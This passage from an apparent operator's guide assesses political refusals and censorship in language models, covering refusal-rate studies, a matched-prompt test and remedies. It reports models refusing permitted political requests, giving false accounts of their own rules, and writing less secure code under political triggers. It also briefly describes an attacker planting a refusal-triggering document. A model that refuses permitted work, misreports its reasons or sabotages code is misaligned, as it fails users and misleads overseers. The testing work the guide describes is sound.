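The operator can limit the damage with the map-reduce pattern, in which the model reads each document separately, so that one refusal doesn't stop it from summarizing the others. The product should still link to the document it could not process, because dropping it silently would let the attacker hide a source.

To test this, an assessor can take a harmless document that the model is known to refuse, add it to a set of ordinary documents, and check whether the customer still gets a summary of the rest. The log should record which document caused the refusal, so that an employee can tell an attack from a legitimate article on a sensitive subject.

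### What remains when an operator runs the model itself

When an operator runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the supplier's filters stay behind because they are separate software, but whatever the model learned in training comes with the weights:

| Restriction | What a tester sees | On the operator's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the question | The same error in every run | Gone |
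| Filter during or after the search | A refusal before the answer starts | Gone, and the operator chooses the search engine |
| Filter on the answer | An answer that stops or disappears | Gone |
| Trained refusal | An apology that may appear in some runs only | Remains |
| Slanted or missing facts | A fluent, incomplete answer | Remains |

Ablove and colleagues saw signs of this training even in the hosted services. DeepSeek gave the same short apology 36 times although no filter had intervened. Qwen was asked in Chinese, in five runs, why China's foreign minister Qin Gang lost his post. It described the dismissal as a normal rotation of officials in one run and cited the official announcement or reports of an affair in the other four.

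The clearest evidence comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), for which the security company CrowdStrike ran the open weights of DeepSeek-R1 with no outside filter. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. In some of these cases, it wrote a detailed plan for the program in its internal reasoning, sometimes with pieces of code, and then declined to help. The Western models in the test almost always wrote the code.

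An operator can also rent an open-weight model from another host, which may add its own filters. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes tests of two DeepSeek models hosted by Google, mostly on machines in the United States, with Google's optional filters switched off. Both models still refused about a third of requests to criticise governments that restrict speech. So moving a model to another country does not remove the refusals it learned in training.

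### How often models refuse political questions

Pan and Xu compared four models from China with five from the United States. They collected 145 questions about events censored on Chinese social media, subjects of Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. Each model received each question in up to 100 separate conversations. These are the refusal rates for questions in Chinese:

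| Model | Origin | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | China | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | China | About 36% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | China | 10% |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 2 (2023 to 2025) | United States | 0% to 2.8% |

Pan and Xu tested whether the Chinese models refused more because they were weaker or had learned from different text. They used 30 of the questions, on subjects that people in China can discuss publicly. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions than on the rest. If weakness or training text explained the whole difference, the Chinese models should have refused these questions about as often as the rest. Switching from Chinese to English also changed each model's refusal rate by less than the difference between the two groups of models.

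These comparisons make deliberate restriction the most likely main cause, but they do not prove it. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least, which is consistent with deliberate restriction. But it also came from a university project, which may be why it refused less. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to produce censorship-safe replies to political questions. If true, this would be more direct evidence of intent.

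Besides refusing to answer, models can give false answers. Pan and Xu found that about 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models they checked. One Chinese model described the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist. This could be censorship, or the model could have made it up because its training data contained little about Liu. Pan and Xu count such answers as a possible sign of censorship, whereas Noels and colleagues exclude them because they doubt that a supplier would train its model to invent facts. An assessor can report these answers separately, since they misinform the customer whatever the cause.

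The models in that study are now outdated, and the Oversight Board's tests from March 2026 are more recent. The board reviews Meta's content decisions and gets its money from a trust that Meta funded, but Meta had no role in the research. The board asked ten models from six suppliers to write a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticism of the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. Calvert notes that the figure for China was 45%.

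The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

An operator should not choose a model from these numbers alone. For the Gemini, DeepSeek and OpenAI models, they contradict the board's separate figures for Taiwan, though the two sets would agree if some rows were swapped. Suppliers have also released newer models since March.

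The cause of the difference is unknown. The board suggests training data, safety training, company policy or a mixture. Part of it may be concern for the user. The request for a flyer began with a statement that there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably have assumed the user was there and might be arrested. When models advised against joining protests in the restrictive places, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for the permissive places. The board worries that models would also refuse to help a protester in Brisbane with a flyer about China. That is plausible, but the prompts did not describe such a person.

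Laws alone can't explain the results either. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, where such criticism is legal, but 7.5% of requests about the other four permissive places. It may have learned that Taiwan is a sensitive subject without learning anything about Taiwanese law.

A tester should record a model's explanations for its responses but not treat them as evidence of the supplier's policy. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, sometimes responded that it could not make protest flyers about any political leader, but it produced all five flyers requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles.

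Noels and colleagues also looked for soft censorship in 156,486 descriptions of political figures, which 14 models wrote in the six official languages of the United Nations. They counted it as soft censorship when a model left out something that most of the others mentioned, such as an accusation of war crimes. Models mostly withheld information about figures from their supplier's own country, and few models both refused often and omitted much. The method can't detect the omission of a fact that nearly all models leave out, and it may wrongly count it as censorship when a model leaves out a popular rumour. The models date from about 2024, but the method still works for any group of models.

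### Do political words make code less secure?

CrowdStrike also tested whether political references in the hidden context affect code quality. It gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks, such as handling a payment, and varied only the description of the customer. With no description, 19% of the programs had security flaws. When the customer was described as an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share with severe flaws rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%.

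In a further test, the researchers asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community. The model built one that worked but let anyone open the administrator's page, which exposed users' data. Every repetition of the test produced a site with severe flaws. The site it built for a football fan club had some flaws, but they were much milder.

Uren (2025), in the Lawfare article *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked its worst results. CrowdStrike tested 121 descriptions but gave an exact rate for only one political example. Each description produced 250 programs (50 tasks, five times each). If the true rate were 19% for all of them, a rough calculation gives about a one in ten chance that at least one of the other 120 would reach 27.2% by luck. Repeated attempts at the same task tend to fail together, which raises that chance.

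CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet led to significantly less secure code, and chance is a less convincing explanation for several related results than for one. But without the rate of vulnerable code for each description, outsiders cannot check how large the effect usually is. Another language model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and it agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 85 programs. That is accurate enough to detect a large effect, but the 9% of errors could distort a small one if they were more common for some descriptions than others.

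CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately taught the model to write bad code. It suggests that political training gave certain names negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. Nobody seems to have published a replication on newer models, so it is better to treat the finding as a reason to test than as an established property of Chinese models. The test is inexpensive for an operator of a coding assistant, who can run the assistant's usual programming tasks with and without the names and places customers are likely to mention. The operator can decide in advance which comparisons matter, and keep or publish all the results rather than only the most striking one.

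### A test with matched prompts

A refusal to criticise one government shows little by itself, since the model may refuse to criticise any. Matched prompts solve this by changing only the country, along with the names that go with it. The assessor of a news service could proceed as follows:

1. Write at least 40 requests that real customers might make, with a blank for the country. They should include summaries of protests, profiles of leaders and explanations of court cases.
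2. Choose several countries that restrict criticism and several that do not. Include the supplier's own country and those where the product's customers live.
3. Add requests on harmless subjects, such as food or railways, for the same countries. If the model also refuses these more often for some countries, politics may not be the cause.
4. For some of the factual requests, list the facts a complete answer must contain before seeing any answers.
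5. Run every request at least five times in a fresh session, in random order and in each language the product supports. Do this once through the product and once with the model alone.
6. Have two people label each answer as complete, incomplete, wrong or refused, and settle their disagreements.
7. Repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

Running the test with and without the rest of the product shows whether the operator's own prompt or filter is responsible. The form of a refusal is also a clue, though it can mislead. An error message, or the same sentence in reply to very different requests, suggests a filter, while an apology whose wording varies suggests training. DeepSeek, however, gave 36 identical apologies without a filter.

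The assessor should define refusal carefully, because a model can fail to do what was asked without saying so. When the Oversight Board asked for a satirical poem and got a flattering one, it counted this as a refusal. A tester who searched only for "I can't help with that" would have counted the poem as compliance.

Changing the country always changes other things too, because some leaders are more famous, some protests are more dangerous, and some countries appear more often in training data. Using several countries in each group reduces the influence of any one of them but does not eliminate these differences. The test can show that customers get less help with some countries than with others, but not that the supplier intended this.

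### How certain is a 20-point difference?

Suppose a test produces the same averages as the Oversight Board's, with an invented 200 prompts in each group. The model refuses 68 prompts about restrictive countries (34%) and 28 about permissive ones (14%). The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 200 + 0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.042, or 4.2 percentage points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference:

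20 ± 1.96 × 4.15 ≈ 20 ± 8, or about 12 to 28 points

Zero is well outside this range, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The operator can be fairly confident that the model treats the two groups differently, but the true gap may not be exactly 20 points.

This calculation assumes 200 independent prompts. If the assessor wrote 40 prompts and ran each five times, the results are less informative, because a prompt that fails once will often fail again. If all five runs always agree, each group has only 40 independent results, and the interval widens to about 2 to 38 points. Running each prompt five times helps find an erratic filter, but writing more prompts narrows the interval more.

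The choice of countries adds further uncertainty because the Oversight Board had thousands of responses but only ten places. After allowing for differences between models, places and the people or institutions criticised, it estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group, with a 95% interval of 2.75 to 27.1. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size could be very different with another ten places.

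### Choosing a remedy

The operator can switch to another model, keep a second one in reserve, run the model itself, or tell customers what happened. The remedies work on different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | Effect on refusals | Effect on slanted answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | Large if the new model passes the same test | Possible, but the new model may have its own slant | New tests of everything else the product does |
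| Fallback model | Large for refusals that the client can recognise | None, because nothing triggers the switch | A second supplier that receives customers' data |
| Self-hosting | Removes the supplier's filters only | None without further training | Machines and staff to run and secure them |
| Explaining the refusal | None, but customers know to look elsewhere | None unless the operator already knows of the slant | Very little |

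Switching models is the simplest remedy if the product depends on the affected subjects. The supplier's nationality is a useful clue but not enough to choose by, since several American models in the Oversight Board's test refused much more often for restrictive countries. Two models from the same supplier can also differ. A news service with many readers interested in one country has reason to consider a model from another country, given the findings of Noels and colleagues.

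An operator can keep a model that is good at most of the work by adding a fallback model. When the client detects a refusal, it sends the request to the fallback. Suppose the first model refuses 34% of the test prompts and the fallback refuses 14%. If the refusals are unrelated, both models will refuse about 5% (0.34 × 0.14). If the fallback refuses only prompts that the first model also refuses, 14% will still fail. Two models trained on similar text will probably be closer to the second case, so the assessor should measure how many prompts both models refuse.

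The fallback must not help people get round refusals that protect others. If the first model refuses to explain how to make a poison, the client should not keep trying other models until one answers. The client can limit the fallback to subjects the operator has approved, such as news and history, and check the request for misuse before sending it to another model.

Self-hosting makes sense if the tests show that filters, not training, cause most of the refusals. The operator can check this before buying machines by renting access to the open-weight model from an unfiltered host for a day. The operator could also train the model further to answer the questions it avoids, but would then have to check that the training had not weakened refusals that prevent real harm. If local law requires the filters, the operator needs legal advice before removing them.

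The shop's list of delivery countries, like its prices and return periods, should come from its own records, so a customer in Taiwan gets the right answer even if the model avoids the subject. A news service can run its own search and display the links beside the summary, so readers can still open the articles if the model refuses or leaves something out.

The Oversight Board wants suppliers to tell users when a law, company policy or government request has affected an answer, and to name the country and the restriction. An operator usually can't do this, because it doesn't know the cause and can't rely on the model's explanation. Instead of showing a vague apology, it can still tell users plainly that the model did not answer, that information on the subject may exist, and where to look for it. The operator should also ask its supplier which government demands affect the model and where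 the supplier documents them. The supplier may not answer fully, but a refusal to reply is worth recording in the assessment.
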